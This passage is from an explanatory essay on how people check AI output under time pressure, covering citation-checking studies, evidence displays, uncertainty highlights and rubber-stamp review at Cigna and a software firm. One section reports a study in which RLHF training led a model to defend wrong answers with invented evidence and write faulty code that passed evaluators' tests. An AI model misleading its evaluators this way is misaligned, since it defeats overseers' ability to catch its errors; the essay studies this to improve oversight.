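| Heat pumps cut bills by 30% in field trials | 20% | 70% | 60 | 2 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Installation takes two days per flat | 10% | 80% | 30 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| The outdoor units will meet local noise limits | 20% | 20% | 200 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
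| The manufacturer was founded in 1974 | 30% | 90% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The manager should check the grant, then the bills, then the installation time. Together, these checks take four of her five minutes. The grant claim is probably right, but it comes first because the whole budget depends on it and the eligibility rules take a minute to look up. The founding date is the claim most likely to be wrong, but nobody at the meeting will care, so checking it would take more time than it saves.

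The noise claim shows why d belongs in the rule. A mistake in it could cause a large loss, but she knows nothing about acoustics, so in four minutes with the source she would catch an error only one time in five. She would do better to ask an engineer, or to tell the meeting that nobody has checked the claim. Either would reduce the loss without her checking anything. So would leaving the claim out, an option people often forget when they have too many claims to check.

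A manager won't fill in a table like this before a meeting, and her guesses would be rough if she did. But the top of the ranking can stay the same even if her guesses are quite bad. The grant would still come first if she had overestimated the loss fivefold. The order of the middle claims is less certain, but mixing them up would do little harm.

The chance p that a claim is wrong is the hardest input to estimate. She might give a higher p to exact figures and to anything that surprises her. A confidence score from the model would also help if it tracked the model's actual errors. Without these clues, she can still rank claims by the consequences of an error, about which she has much better information than the AI does.

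### What happens when people are hurried

The people in these studies largely set their own pace. Experiments with time limits suggest that an AI system's training can also make its mistakes harder to catch in the time allowed.

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, with three to ten minutes for each. Some answers were about long passages of text, and others were computer programs. After training, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved its wrong answers rose by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programs.

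This could happen because the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. Its programs also became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed the simple tests the evaluators had designed. In terms of the rule, training on approval had lowered d, the chance that a check of a given length would reveal an error. This resembles the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which a model rewarded for what a person can see in three minutes isn't rewarded for avoiding mistakes that take ten minutes to find.

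Developers have since replaced the models in that study, and many now also train models on tasks that software can mark, such as mathematics with known answers. That should weaken the effect on such tasks, but it helps less with a report on heat pumps, where the reward may still depend on someone's impression of the text. The study also compared models rather than time limits, so it does not show how many more errors the same people would have caught with an extra five minutes.

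In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had participants solve logic puzzles with different forms of AI assistance, with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed how people used the assistance and made some forms more useful relative to others. How much a person tended to overrely on the AI was also a key predictor of how they used it. A design that works well in an unhurried experiment may therefore not be the best one for a busy hospital, or for everyone who works there.

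Relying on the AI under time pressure can be reasonable. If the AI is right 90% of the time and a hurried person working alone is right 70% of the time, she should usually accept its answer. But doing so makes her a poor safeguard against the AI's errors, which are the reason for having an oversight rule.

The studies here don't show how the detection rate rises with each extra second of checking. People caught 74% of errors at about 46 seconds per answer in one experiment and 52% of misleading claims at about four minutes per verdict in another, but the difference mostly reflects how hard the claims were. If detection at 15 seconds were still 60%, the manager should skim all 20 claims, because she would catch 1.2 of the two errors on average, compared with 0.44 if she checked six claims at random. If it fell to 10%, skimming would catch only 0.2, and she should check fewer claims properly.

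### A reported 1.2 seconds per case

Organisations also limit how long people can spend checking, often without saying so. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, long enough to read about five words. The investigation was based on internal records and interviews with former staff.

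Cigna's PxDx system compared the code for a test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis code. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the claim went to a company doctor, who had to sign the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that 50 cases took about ten seconds. According to an internal scorecard, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

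At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a doctor needed five minutes to open each file and think about it, the same denials would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. The former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. Former executives also said that the ordinary process, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so it had made more sense to pay the cheaper claims.

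Cigna disputes this account. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software that matches codes, and said that it was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. It said that PxDx applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. A longer reply, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, adds that the system automatically paid 94% of the claims it reviewed, that medical directors reviewed the rest and had no incentive to deny claims, and that patients who used doctors in Cigna's network should not normally have received a bill. The Becker's summary of the reply, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, describes the medical directors' work as individual review by a physician, with no more than 50 claims sent at a time.

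Much of this is compatible with what ProPublica reported. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims that the software did not pay, it handled about five million claims in two months and paid most of them promptly. The dispute is over what "review" meant for the remaining 6%. A batch limit of 50 doesn't settle that, because the former doctor's figure of ten seconds was also for a batch of 50. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it has not said in its published replies how long they spent on each claim.

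Courts have not settled it either. *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that a federal judge in California had let part of a class action proceed. The judge dismissed the six named plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but allowed them to try again. According to the parties' joint stipulation of August 2026 in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp*, they were still exchanging evidence, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages.

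Cigna says PxDx was not AI, but it resembles the automated filtering that many AI companies now favour. It shows that filtering cases does not by itself give reviewers time to think about the rest. If ProPublica's figures are right, the software removed 94% of the work, but the doctors still had only about a second for each remaining case.

Errors in such a system can also stay hidden if few people appeal. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If people appealed wrong denials at that rate, 1,000 of them would lead to about 50 appeals. One patient in ProPublica's report appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his vitamin D test. He lost, then won before an outside reviewer seven months after the test.

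### When output doubles and reviewers do not

A company can also run short of checking time by producing more work to check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was the pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

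The company hit its target in the tenth month. Each active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

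These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests grew so much. Suppose the company had 100 pull requests in early 2025 and 310 in April 2026, and the review shares apply to those dates. Of the first 100, about 39 received a written comment, 50 a silent approval and 11 no human review. Of the 310, about 65 received a comment, 150 a silent approval and 100 no human review. Developers commented on more pull requests, but the number that got no human review grew about ninefold.

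The number of reviews with comments grew to about 1.7 times its earlier level, not much more than the growth in the number of reviewers. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. We would expect this if each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of attention for careful review and clicked "approve" on the rest.

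A reviewer who leaves no comments may still have read the change closely and had nothing to add, perhaps because an AI tool had already pointed out the obvious problems. The researchers counted reviews and comments but didn't measure how long reviewers spent on them. Developers also chose when and how much to use AI, and the study covered a single company, which gave them unlimited access to the tools and may not be typical.

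The thinner review did not visibly lower quality. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also not especially likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged. Someone who favours automated checks could reasonably consider this a success, since the company doubled its output and moved much of the checking to software without any obvious breakage.

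It might also mean that the old human reviews had not been catching many serious bugs, or that the new bugs take longer to surface. He and his colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and point out that reverts and quick fixes don't capture many defects and maintenance problems. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but total output rose faster, so reverts made up a smaller share of it. A developer can only revert a faulty change after somebody has noticed the fault, which may take longer when fewer colleagues have read the code.

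## Whether people use the evidence they are given

The manager could check more in her five minutes if her report showed the evidence beside each claim and she looked at it. Designers who want to make checking easier are counting on people to look, and several research teams have observed what people do when a source is one click away.

### How often people open a source

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates asked nine AI systems set questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and judged whether the answers were accurate. The researchers gave no instructions about references, but they logged each time a student hovered over or clicked on one. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still rated their satisfaction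 with most systems above 4 out of 5, including systems whose references the researchers had graded as less accurate.

This preliminary study had very few participants and used the systems of July 2025. Cursor movements also cannot show whether a student read a link's title without touching it. A low click rate might also be reasonable. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if 12% is the share of references that students clicked, they opened about one per answer. That is a decent spot check for a low-stakes question about leaves. But the researchers had asked these students to judge accuracy, which is more prompting to check than most people get.

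A larger experiment also found that people seldom checked citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people type ten questions of their own into a website in March 2024. The site passed the questions to ChatGPT and returned answers of up to three sentences with no citation, one citation or five. The study counted a citation as checked if someone held the cursor over its number to see the web address. People saw 1,976 answers with citations and checked a citation on 193 of them, just under 10%. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked any. A web address may show who published the source, but it can't show whether the page supports the claim. So at most a tenth of these answers got the kind of check that would catch the most common citation error, a source that doesn't support the claim.

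Participants earned two dollars and had no use for the answers, while the housing manager has a budget to defend. Higher stakes probably make people look at the evidence more often, but they don't guarantee it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to AI advisers that make things up, cites a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Many of these involve citations to court decisions that do not exist, which a lawyer could discover by looking them up. The database doesn't show how many other lawyers checked their citations, so it is of little use for estimating how common it is to skip the check.

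### Unopened citations still raise trust

Citations can affect what people believe even when nobody opens them. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Some participants saw random citations taken from answers to other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might link to a page about mortgages. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. The extra trust was absent for answers where someone had hovered over a random citation. These answers scored 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference could easily be chance.

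People also generally gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that doubt leads people to check, which is plausible, but seeing a poor source could equally have caused the doubt. The website produced its "valid" citations by getting an answer from ChatGPT, then searching Google for pages relevant to it and attaching the top results. The pages were on the right topic, but the answer had not come from them, and readers had no way to tell.

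Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people, chosen to represent American adults, answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine searches on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Those who saw reference links trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them with a friend. The effect was larger among people with less education. Broken, invalid or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

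Random citations reduced trust somewhat in one experiment, while invented citations did not in the other, probably because a random citation looks wrong as soon as its address appears, whereas an invented one usually looks relevant. Most real AI errors are of the kind that is harder to notice, such as the pages Onweller and colleagues found that were on the right topic but did not support the claim.

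Neither experiment counted how many wrong answers people accepted, and higher trust is only a problem when the answer is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues argue that researchers too often fail to distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer without checking it, check it and miss the error, or doubt it and rely on it anyway. In one experiment they describe, 77 people did tasks with an AI whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who relied on it most tended to paste in whole paragraphs, and accepted false statements even after hesitating over them.

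The review's evidence on reliance is more favorable to citations. It draws on a large preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. This finding is compatible with the results on trust if sources help the people who use them and reassure everyone else.

The net effect then depends on how many people check the citations. Suppose, as an invented example, that readers accept 60% of wrong answers when there are no citations. With citations, the 10% who check them accept only 30% of wrong answers, while the other 90% feel reassured and accept 65%. Overall, readers accept 61.5%, slightly more than before. If 40% checked, the figure would fall to 51%. A feature that halves errors among the people who use it could therefore fail to reduce errors across all users.

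### Three kinds of evidence compared

The experiment by Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, the Australian science agency, shows what happens after people open the evidence. They discarded responses on any article where a participant seemed not to have used the evidence, and replaced participants who seemed not to have used it on two or more of the three articles. The results therefore describe people who looked at the evidence, so any failures can't be explained by people not looking, which was the main explanation in the studies above.

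The participants were 162 American adults, recruited online and divided into three groups of 54. Each person judged 15 AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. For each article, the answers gave the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers asked the same model to write plausible wrong ones. One article described a way to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse, by leaving carrion for its predators. The false answer gave the location as Alberta instead of Scotland. The article's main finding was that the feeding had reduced nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The false version reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator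 sightings, which sounds just as likely to anyone who hasn't read the article.

One group could open and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The last group saw an explanation by a language model and had no access to the article. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Evidence | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
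|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The derivation is short. Of every 100 answers, 70 were right and 30 were wrong. People with the full article accepted 71.5 and judged 85.7 correctly. Let x be the number of wrong answers they accepted. They then accepted 71.5 − x right answers and rejected 30 − x wrong ones, and these are their correct judgements:

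(71.5 − x) + (30 − x) = 85.7

This gives x = 7.9, or 26% of the 30 wrong answers. The same calculation gives 5.8 (19%) for the passages and about 17.9 (60%) for the explanations.

The researchers also plot each group's accuracy on the wrong answers alone. People given explanations did much worse than those given the full article, by 1.18 standard deviations, and much worse than those given the passages, by 1.78. Both the order of the groups and the wider gap with the passages match the arithmetic.

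People who read explanations accepted far more wrong answers but hardly ever rejected a right one, so the differences in overall accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. A company that tested the three designs and looked only at overall accuracy could reasonably have picked the explanations, which were the fastest and scored highest for usefulness.

Under signal detection theory, the derived rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanations, so the three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The criterion (c), or how much doubt people needed before they rejected an answer, was about 0.35 with the article, 0.07 with the passages and 1.15 with the explanations. These values are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that the explanations mainly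 made people more reluctant to reject answers, and that the passages made them somewhat less reluctant.

If accepting a wrong answer is no worse than rejecting a right one, people do best with the full article, making about 14 mistakes per 100 answers, against 17 with the passages and 19 with the explanations. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times the harm, they do best with the passages. Counting each rejected right answer as one unit of harm, the total per 100 answers is 69 with the passages, 85 with the article and about 180 with the explanations.

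The explanations were probably unusually persuasive. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, and they kept those replies. They had told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct, so people mistook what were mostly defences of the answers for checks. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with an AI that looks for errors, though it may show roughly what happens when a user asks a chatbot why its answer is right.

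Participants did not seem to realize that they were doing badly. Average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups. People given explanations trusted them about as much as the other groups trusted the article or the passages. But they had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, scoring it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups, although its answers were wrong just as often. The researchers suggest a possible feedback loop in which people accept more answers, conclude that the AI must be accurate, and then check less critically.

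The effect of the evidence also depended on the kind of answer. For simple answers, such as a location, accuracy was about the same with all three kinds of evidence. For answers that combined several parts of the article, such as the main finding or a list of threats, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. People with passages accepted fewer of these answers, perhaps because they rejected what three paragraphs could not confirm. This analysis was exploratory and covered only five kinds of answer, so the result is tentative and needs follow-up. Still, most of what matters in the manager's report combines information in this way.

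The study was also limited by its participants, who were members of the public with no stake in the animals or the data. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might be less willing to accept an explanation. The false answers were entirely false, and a subtler error, such as a dropped "up to", would probably have been harder to catch with any of the three forms of evidence. Participants also could not combine these forms, as a user with both an explanation and a link could.

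### Whether cheaper evidence is enough

One view is that people check when checking takes little effort, so evidence works by reducing that effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which Blanchard and colleagues include in their review, set out to test this. People solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the advice less work than solving the maze. This could be because following a route drawn through a large maze to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier than finding the way out yourself, while in a small maze you could find the way out almost as quickly.

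In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. Someone shown a route through a maze can verify it by tracing it. But someone reading a clear paragraph on why heat pumps cut bills by 30% would need the trial data to know whether the claim is true. She can check whether the explanation is coherent, but a false claim can have a coherent explanation too.

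The CSIRO experiment casts doubt on the idea that making evidence quicker and easier to use is enough to improve checking. The explanations took the least time and no more reported effort than the passages, yet people who read them missed the most errors. Adding Fok and Weld's condition makes the idea fit the result much better. Passages from the article gave people something to compare the answer with, in 28% less time than the full article took, while the explanations gave them only another AI's claims about the answer.

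A check is worth making when p × d × L > c, and an explanation can change both c and d. It lowers c by shortening the check, but it may lower d, the chance of catching an error, by just as much. In her five minutes, the manager could check 11 claims at 25.4 seconds each instead of six, but she would catch 40% of the errors in them instead of 74%, so she would find about as many errors either way.

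People can skip checks sensibly only if they have some idea of d, the share of errors a check catches, and the participants in the CSIRO experiment apparently had none. Those whose check caught 40% of errors were as confident as those whose check caught 81%. The choice to rely on an explanation may be reasoned and still go wrong, because people can feel they have checked thoroughly when they haven't. Making evidence easier to check helps most when the evidence is a piece of the source itself.

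### Why checking a source is hard

People who intend to check their sources also run into practical problems. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud as they spent half an hour on a task from their own work, using an AI tool of their choice. The participants did not know the study was about checking. Nine said outright that they did not trust language models, though they used them anyway.

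Much of the trouble came from finding the right passage. One researcher copied the phrase "mind perception theory" from ChatGPT into the search box of the cited paper and got no results. She found the passage when she searched again without the word "theory". Other searches failed because the AI had reworded the source, or because people had forgotten the exact words by the time they opened the paper. Some links led to the wrong page or an obsolete one. A researcher working in a new area asked three times for sources and received invented references in perfect academic format.

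The answers also tended to look more relevant than they were. Many opened by restating the question, and the titles of the cited papers seemed to fit. One researcher wanted papers on the use of storytelling in designing for people with health conditions. The first answer opened by mentioning storytelling, but the papers it listed were not really about it. The researcher noticed this only after a second answer, and first reread the earlier prompt, assuming the mistake was there. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an "illusion of relevance". It makes checking more work, because the reader has to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant.

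Labels can also cause underreliance, where a checker rejects a useful source. The same researcher opened a paper in Consensus, a search tool for academic work, which wrongly labelled it a systematic review. The researcher did not want systematic reviews, so they trusted the label and discarded the paper.

Some of the decisions to skip a check were sensible. One participant noticed that a summary named the wrong version of a model, but let it pass because the difference did not affect her task. Six of the 16 participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. This saves effort on claims they later drop, and an error does little harm until someone relies on it. But they may forget which claims they never checked. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also cite research showing that what people initially accept as true continues to influence their reasoning.

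Other decisions were harder to defend. One researcher, who had received inaccurate quotations before, checked one quotation, found it in the paper, and did not check the next two. If one quotation in five were wrong, a single check would still pass 80% of the time, so one success is weak evidence about the rest. People summarising papers they already knew checked the points that clashed with what they remembered, while people new to a paper often accepted the whole summary, even though they were less able to notice an error and had more to lose from one. The study may undercount skipped checks, because people thinking aloud seldom mention checks that did not occur to them.

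Much of this would also be true of citations by human authors. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 researchers with experience of peer review. When asked what made it hard to check whether citations supported a paper's claims, 88% said lack of time, 63% trouble finding the exact statement in the source, 47% mental effort, 43% unfamiliarity with the field and 40% lack of access to the cited paper. Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey, so those who did may care about citations more than most.

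Designers can do something about the second complaint on that list. When Fang and colleagues asked reviewers what tools they would like, the reviewers most often asked for help finding the exact supporting passage. The CSIRO participants who received three passages had something close to this. Such help would not be enough for a reader who finds the passage but doesn't understand it, which is what worried the reviewers who mentioned unfamiliar fields.

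Fang and colleagues also describe what can happen when nobody reads the source. A short 1980 letter reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who took narcotics and had no history of addiction. Later papers have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. By 2017, fewer than 20% of the citations had mentioned that the letter was about hospital patients, although much addiction begins with use at home. These citations would pass the two easiest tests, because the letter exists and is on the right topic. A reader would have to open the letter and notice the words "in hospitals" to see the problem.

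### What a summary leaves out

A summary can also mislead by omission, which leaves the reader no claim to compare with a source. Suppose the manager's tool read ten field trials of heat pumps but summarised only the eight in which bills fell. Every sentence could be accurate and supported by its citation, and she could check them all without learning that bills rose in the other two trials.

To find an omission, she has to read the source and look for what the summary left out. At average reading speed, one 1,500-word page would take her about six minutes, which is more than she has for the whole report. People ask for summaries to avoid this reading, so checking for omissions takes roughly as much time as the summary saved.

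Retrieved passages are little help in noticing what an answer leaves out. The software in the CSIRO experiment chose paragraphs by how well they matched the answer, so a threat to the animal that the answer omitted would not have affected its choice. Irons and colleagues cite work by Butcher and colleagues in which people extracted information from documents faster with retrieved passages than with the full text, but missed more of the key points. The passages that helped people catch false statements may therefore be much less useful for catching omissions. The CSIRO experiment could not have shown this, because its wrong answers contained false statements rather than omissions.

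A summary can also keep the main facts but change the impression they give. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that when researchers had language models summarise product reviews, the summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases. For example, a review that praised a headset but complained at length about its battery might become a summary that mentions only the praise.

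The researchers then asked 70 people to read either original reviews or summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, which the university misreports as "32% more likely" to buy. More importantly, the researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so the gap shows how far a slanted summary can move people, not what a typical one does. Most of the models were small or old, and newer ones may slant less. The results also reflect only what participants said they would buy, not actual purchases.

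Changes of emphasis are hard to catch because no single sentence reveals them. If six of ten tenants complain about noise and the summary reads "tenants were broadly positive, though some mentioned noise", the manager can find a tenant who was positive and several who mentioned noise. She would have to read most of the comments to see that the balance was wrong. She might do that with ten short comments, but some research agents return a hundred or more links, and then she will have to take the selection on trust or ask someone who already knows the subject whether anything is missing.

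## Whether showing uncertainty helps people catch errors

The manager has time for about six checks and has to guess which claims to check. An AI tool could help by marking the claims it is most likely to have got wrong. Any such mark is an uncertainty display. For the claim that heat pumps cut bills by 30%, her tool might add "70% confident", begin the sentence with "I'm not sure, but", or print the 30% on a red background. It might also carry a single notice that AI can make mistakes, as most chatbots do.

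Showing uncertainty helps a reviewer catch errors only if the marked claims are wrong more often than the rest and the reviewer notices and understands the marks. The reviewer also needs a way to check the marked claims, such as a source to open or an engineer to call. Experiments on uncertainty displays seem to contradict each other, and much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in which of these conditions they met.

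### Calibration and discrimination

An AI system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose it gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and another 50 at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. Its calibration is perfect. If only 35 of the first 50 were right, it would be overconfident by 20 percentage points on half of its answers. Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Here:

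ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

The manager needs discrimination as well as calibration, meaning the tool should show higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. A tool that is right 80% of the time could print "80% confident" beside every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but this wouldn't help her decide what to check. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A general disclaimer scores 0.5 because it applies equally to every answer.

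Confidence figures come from three main sources, according to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). Software can read the probability the model gave each word as it wrote, ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. All of these can mislead. A low word probability may only mean that the model could just as well have written "reduced" as "cut". *IUQ* (2026) adds that word probabilities become a poorer guide as answers get longer, and proposes splitting a long answer into separate claims and questioning the model on each one. Models that rate their own confidence tend to rate it too high. Asking several times cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

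### What a good display could save

Suppose an AI tool gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and flags 30 answers, 15 of them wrong. In the CSIRO experiment, people with the full article caught about 74% of wrong answers, rejected about 9% of right ones and took about 46 seconds per check. The table applies those figures to four ways of working through the 100 answers.

| What the reader does | Time | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Errors left |
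|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 30 answers at random | 23 minutes | 4.4 | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| Checks the 30 flagged answers | 23 minutes | 11.1 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Rejects the 30 flagged answers unread | None | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Checks all 100 answers | 76 minutes | 14.8 | 7.2 | 5.2 |

The reader catches about 11 errors by checking the flagged answers, compared with four if she spent the same time checking answers at random. Few other changes to her tool would help as much as flagging.

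The other 70 answers still contain five errors. Their error rate is 7%, compared with 20% for the whole set, so she is right to trust them more than before. But she may well assume they are all correct and check none of them, whereas 30 random checks from the whole set would have included one or two of those five errors. The AI also gave these wrong answers with confidence, so the errors may be harder than average for a person to spot.

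Whether the display helps depends on what she would have done without it. A hurried reader who could manage only 30 checks catches about seven more errors with it. A careful reader who would have checked all 100 answers, and now checks only the flagged ones, saves 53 minutes but misses nearly four more errors. She can use the test p × d × L > c to decide whether to stop at the flagged answers. Half of them are wrong, so a 46-second check on one is worthwhile if an error would lose her more than about two minutes. Checking an unflagged answer is worthwhile only if an error would lose her more than about 14 minutes. She should therefore still check the claim about the government grant, even if it isn't flagged.

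For *SpanUQ* (2026), researchers labelled short stretches of text from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, as uncertain when the model's repeated attempts disagreed. Outside annotators judged 2,000 stretches and found errors in 78% of the 291 with high uncertainty and 8.6% of the rest, or about 226 errors in the first group and 147 in the second. A reader could have found about 60% of the errors by checking 15% of the stretches. The other 40% were mostly claims that the model got wrong in the same way on every attempt.

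A display of fixed quality becomes less useful as the AI improves. The imaginary display flags 75% of wrong answers and about 19% of right ones. If only two answers in 100 were wrong, it would flag about 20 of the 100, and one or two of those would be errors. A reader who checks a dozen flagged answers and finds nothing wrong may reasonably stop checking them.

### Highlights that prompted a second question

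The best evidence for highlights comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between pairs of SUVs. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a correct answer.

Their first experiment, which had no highlights, gave 90 people either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. On four easy pairs of cars, both groups chose correctly more than nine times in ten. Across all the tasks, people took an average of 1.6 minutes with the AI tool and 3.4 with the search engine. The fifth pair included a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, because it gave the figure with the seats up. On this pair, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, but only 47% of those with the AI did. Of the 51 people using the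 AI, 30 asked only one question. The AI gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. The two groups nevertheless rated their tools as about equally reliable.

The second experiment gave 120 people an AI tool and varied only the colours. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw the remaining measurements in green. On the pair where the tool erred, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those with red highlights and 58% of those with red and green. The difference between the two highlighted groups could easily be due to chance.

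People did better mainly because they asked follow-up questions. In the two highlighted groups, 24 people began the second, easy pair by asking for a direct comparison of the cars, and five followed up. On the third, hard pair, 31 began that way and 15 followed up. In the plain-text group, 19 people began both pairs with such a question, and only two followed up on either. So the highlights prompted more checking where the answer was wrong, rather than just making people warier in general.

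These results are modest, though. The highlights took people from being reliably misled to doing roughly as well as a coin toss between the two cars, and about half of those who saw a warning on their first comparison never asked a second question. The setup also made errors easier to catch and correct. Spatharioti and her colleagues had arranged for the errors to come with low confidence, and had supplied the tool with correct measurements for everything except the first query on the hard pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. In ordinary use, the same AI may well repeat its mistake when asked again.

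The researchers also had to use GPT-3, an older model, because they could not get word probabilities from GPT-3.5. They cite an earlier experiment with programmers, led by Helena Vasconcelos, in which highlights based on word probabilities worked less well than highlights on the code that programmers were most likely to edit. A low word probability may only mean that the model could have written a line another way, while programmers want to know whether the line needs changing.

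### Doubt that the reader cannot settle

In other experiments, people have understood the signal but still not made better decisions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people read AI answers and estimate the chance that each was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered questions from a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

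The models' internal confidence, which readers could not see, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The display in the 100-answer example would also score 0.78, so that example is plausible. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly erred by rating the answers too highly. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the information in the models' internal confidence about which answers were wrong.

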